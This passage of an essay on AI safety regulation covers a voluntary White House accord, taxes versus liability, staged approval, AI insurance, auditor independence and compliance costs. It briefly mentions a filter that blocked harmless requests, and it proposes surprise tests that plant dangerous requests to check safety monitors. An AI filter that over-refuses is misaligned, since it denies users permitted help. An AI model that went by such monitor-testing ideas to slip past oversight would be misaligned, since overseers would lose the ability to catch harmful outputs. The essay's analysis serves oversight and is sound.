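A rule that covers all competitors can lead every firm to use safeguards without putting any of them at a disadvantage, which one company's promise cannot do. In the earlier two-firm example, a firm gains at most 4 by skipping safeguards. A penalty of 5 on any firm that skips them would lead both to use them, so each would earn 10 instead of 6 and neither would pay the penalty. If the penalty applied to only one firm, that firm would use safeguards and earn 3, while its rival would skip them and earn 14. The June order was similarly uneven because it removed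 Anthropic's best models from the market and left its competitors' models on sale.

### The accord's deadlines

The six companies that signed the White House accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

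The accord originally had no dates, but the companies accepted several after meeting with the government's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to have a team monitoring the safety of its models, an outside auditor, and a public timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

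Much of this takes little extra work for companies that already publish safety frameworks. It may still fill a gap, since Stelling and colleagues found that seven of 12 developers scored zero on internal audit. Although the accord is voluntary, signatories may also feel pressure to comply, since all of them had seen in June what the government could do to a company that displeased it. In October the task force told developers to report incidents, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

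A threat of this kind can make companies keep a voluntary promise, but it is a poor guide to which safeguards they need. A developer knows what California can fine it for but can only guess what would provoke another letter from the Commerce Department. Its safest guess is whatever officials are likely to notice.

### Why taxes or liability alone may fail

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles start from the fact that, before people use a new system, nobody knows how much it will harm outsiders. This uncertainty complicates the textbook remedy for an externality, a tax equal to the harm.

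The system in the earlier example earns its developer 1 and gives others 3 if it is safe, but does 30 of harm in total if it is not. If there is a 30% chance that it is unsafe, the expected harm is 9. A tax of 9 on release would stop the developer from ever releasing the system, even though there is a 70% chance that it is safe and worth having. A tax below the developer's profit might allow the release, but it would allow the release of an unsafe system too. If the tax is the same whether or not the developer tests the system first, it gives the developer no reason to test.

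The advantage of liability is that developers pay only when their systems cause harm. But liability alone is too weak if the developer can't pay for all the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues find that requiring tests or official approval isn't enough on its own either. When testing is cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability comes close to the best outcome, even if the developer can pay only part of the damages.

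They therefore favour approval in stages. A developer first releases the system to a limited group, and the regulator checks the effects before the developer releases it to everyone. In the example, society would lose 6.2 on average if the system went to everyone at once. If a trial with 1% of users first revealed whether the system was safe, an unsafe system would do 0.3 of harm instead of 30, and society would still get nearly all of the benefit of a safe one. Society would then gain about 2.7 on average, before subtracting the loss from delay.

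Anthropic voluntarily ran something like this trial with its limited release of Mythos Preview. If the law required the trial, neither that developer nor its rivals would profit from skipping it.

The calculation assumes that a trial with 1% of users does 1% of the harm. This is reasonable for a model that gives bad medical advice but wrong for one that could help somebody start an epidemic, because a single user would be enough. A small trial can also miss the danger. If 100 of 10 million users are malicious, a random 1% would contain one of them on average, and a group of carefully vetted organisations would probably contain none. Staged approval is therefore better at finding accidents than rare misuse, for which the regulator would have to rely on testers who deliberately try to break the safeguards.

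### What insurance can do

Insurance could turn the risk of a distant disaster into a yearly expense. Suppose the developer in the main example can pay at most $1 billion of the possible $10 billion harm. With a 1% yearly chance of disaster, cover for $1 billion costs at least $10 million a year, and a safeguard that halves the chance saves $5 million. If the law made the developer insure the full $10 billion, the premium would be $100 million and the safeguard would save $50 million, which equals its value to society. The developer would then buy the $20 million safeguard even without a private co-benefit.

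Insurance can encourage a developer to adopt a safeguard only if the insurer notices the safeguard and lowers the premium. Courts must also be likely to hold the developer liable, since an insurer won't charge for a harm that nobody will have to pay for.

Insurance can also make matters worse, because a developer that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by making customers pay the first part of any loss, inspecting them, charging careful ones less, and refusing to pay when a customer has broken the terms. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Insurance is most likely to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, because the market already punishes companies for products that harm their buyers.

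Trout doubts that suitable insurance will appear without government action, and proposes a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to buy cover for catastrophes, ideally from one specialised insurer that they own jointly. The law would forbid a developer to use an insurer that it alone owns, since that would amount to insuring itself. Trout's employer insures AI systems and has an interest in such a mandate, although it did not fund the research.

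For now, many insurers would rather not cover AI risks. Verisk, whose standard forms are common in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for several kinds of business policy. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. One fear is that a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas insurers rely on most customers making no claim in a given year.

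Others sell cover on conditions.

| Seller | What it covers | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Losses when an AI product performs worse than its maker promised | Munich Re assesses the product's performance first |
| Armilla, with insurers at Lloyd's of London | Damages and legal costs from faulty chatbots and other AI tools | The tool must have fallen below the standard that Armilla measured at the start |
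| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Up to $50 million of losses caused by AI agents | The agent must pass an audit against the company's own safety standard |

These policies mostly suit businesses that build or use AI products. They could improve safeguards against an agent's mistakes, because a business that wants cover will prefer a model that passes the insurer's tests. The exclusions have a similar effect, because a bank without cover for its chatbot's errors has more reason to ask the developer for a safer model or a promise of compensation. Both mainly push developers to address harm to the buyer.

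A policy of $50 million would cover 0.5% of the $10 billion harm in the main example. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though some of the newspaper's sources gave a lower figure. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for claims. Setting money aside helps pay victims, but it doesn't involve an outside insurer who could inspect the safeguards or charge less for good ones.

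### Who chooses the auditor

Insurers, regulators and customers can use an audit to find out whether a safeguard exists and works. Anthropic's contractors worked without their filters for eleven months, and an auditor checking the settings quarterly would probably have noticed much sooner.

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who finds serious faults may lose the client. Evidence from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this matters a great deal. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited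 cut their pollution.

Auditing an AI developer is harder than measuring smoke, because experts disagree about what to measure and few people have the skills. But the six signatories could adopt most of the Gujarat arrangement within the accord by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. This would cost about the same as hiring auditors separately, but the signatories might not accept an auditor they could not dismiss.

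### Cost, box-ticking and the advantage of size

Opponents of such rules object first to their cost. The paperwork costs little compared with training a leading model, but a badly aimed rule can waste a lot of users' time, as with Fable 5's stricter filter, and this can be the larger burden. Regulators can partly address this by asking for both the share of attacks that a filter misses and the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Developers could then no longer satisfy officials just by blocking more requests.

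The worry about box-ticking is better supported. Trout cites critics who found that some insurers encouraged customers to follow safety procedures only for show or to hide information, and that some charged too little for a risk to attract more customers. A company could meet the accord's deadline by hiring an auditor by 31 December, even if it gave the auditor nothing to examine. Liability partly addresses this problem because it depends on what happened, not on which forms the company completed. For disasters that have not happened yet, surprise tests are probably the best substitute. An inspector learns more by planting a dangerous request and checking whether the monitor catches it than by reading the monitoring policy.

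Rules can also favour large companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. A large developer might even support such a rule instead of fighting it. California addresses this by applying its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the European maximum fine rises with turnover.

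Exempting small companies leaves a gap, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A small company could release a highly capable open-weight model and have far fewer duties under California law than Anthropic does. Basing the duties on what a model can do would close the gap, but every developer would have to test for dangerous abilities before knowing whether the rules applied.

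Compulsory insurance is hardest on small companies, since some of them would be unable to find insurance they could afford. That would keep out competitors who might have built something useful. But a company that can't get insurance for a $10 billion harm couldn't pay for the harm itself either, so without the requirement its potential victims would carry that risk without being paid for it.
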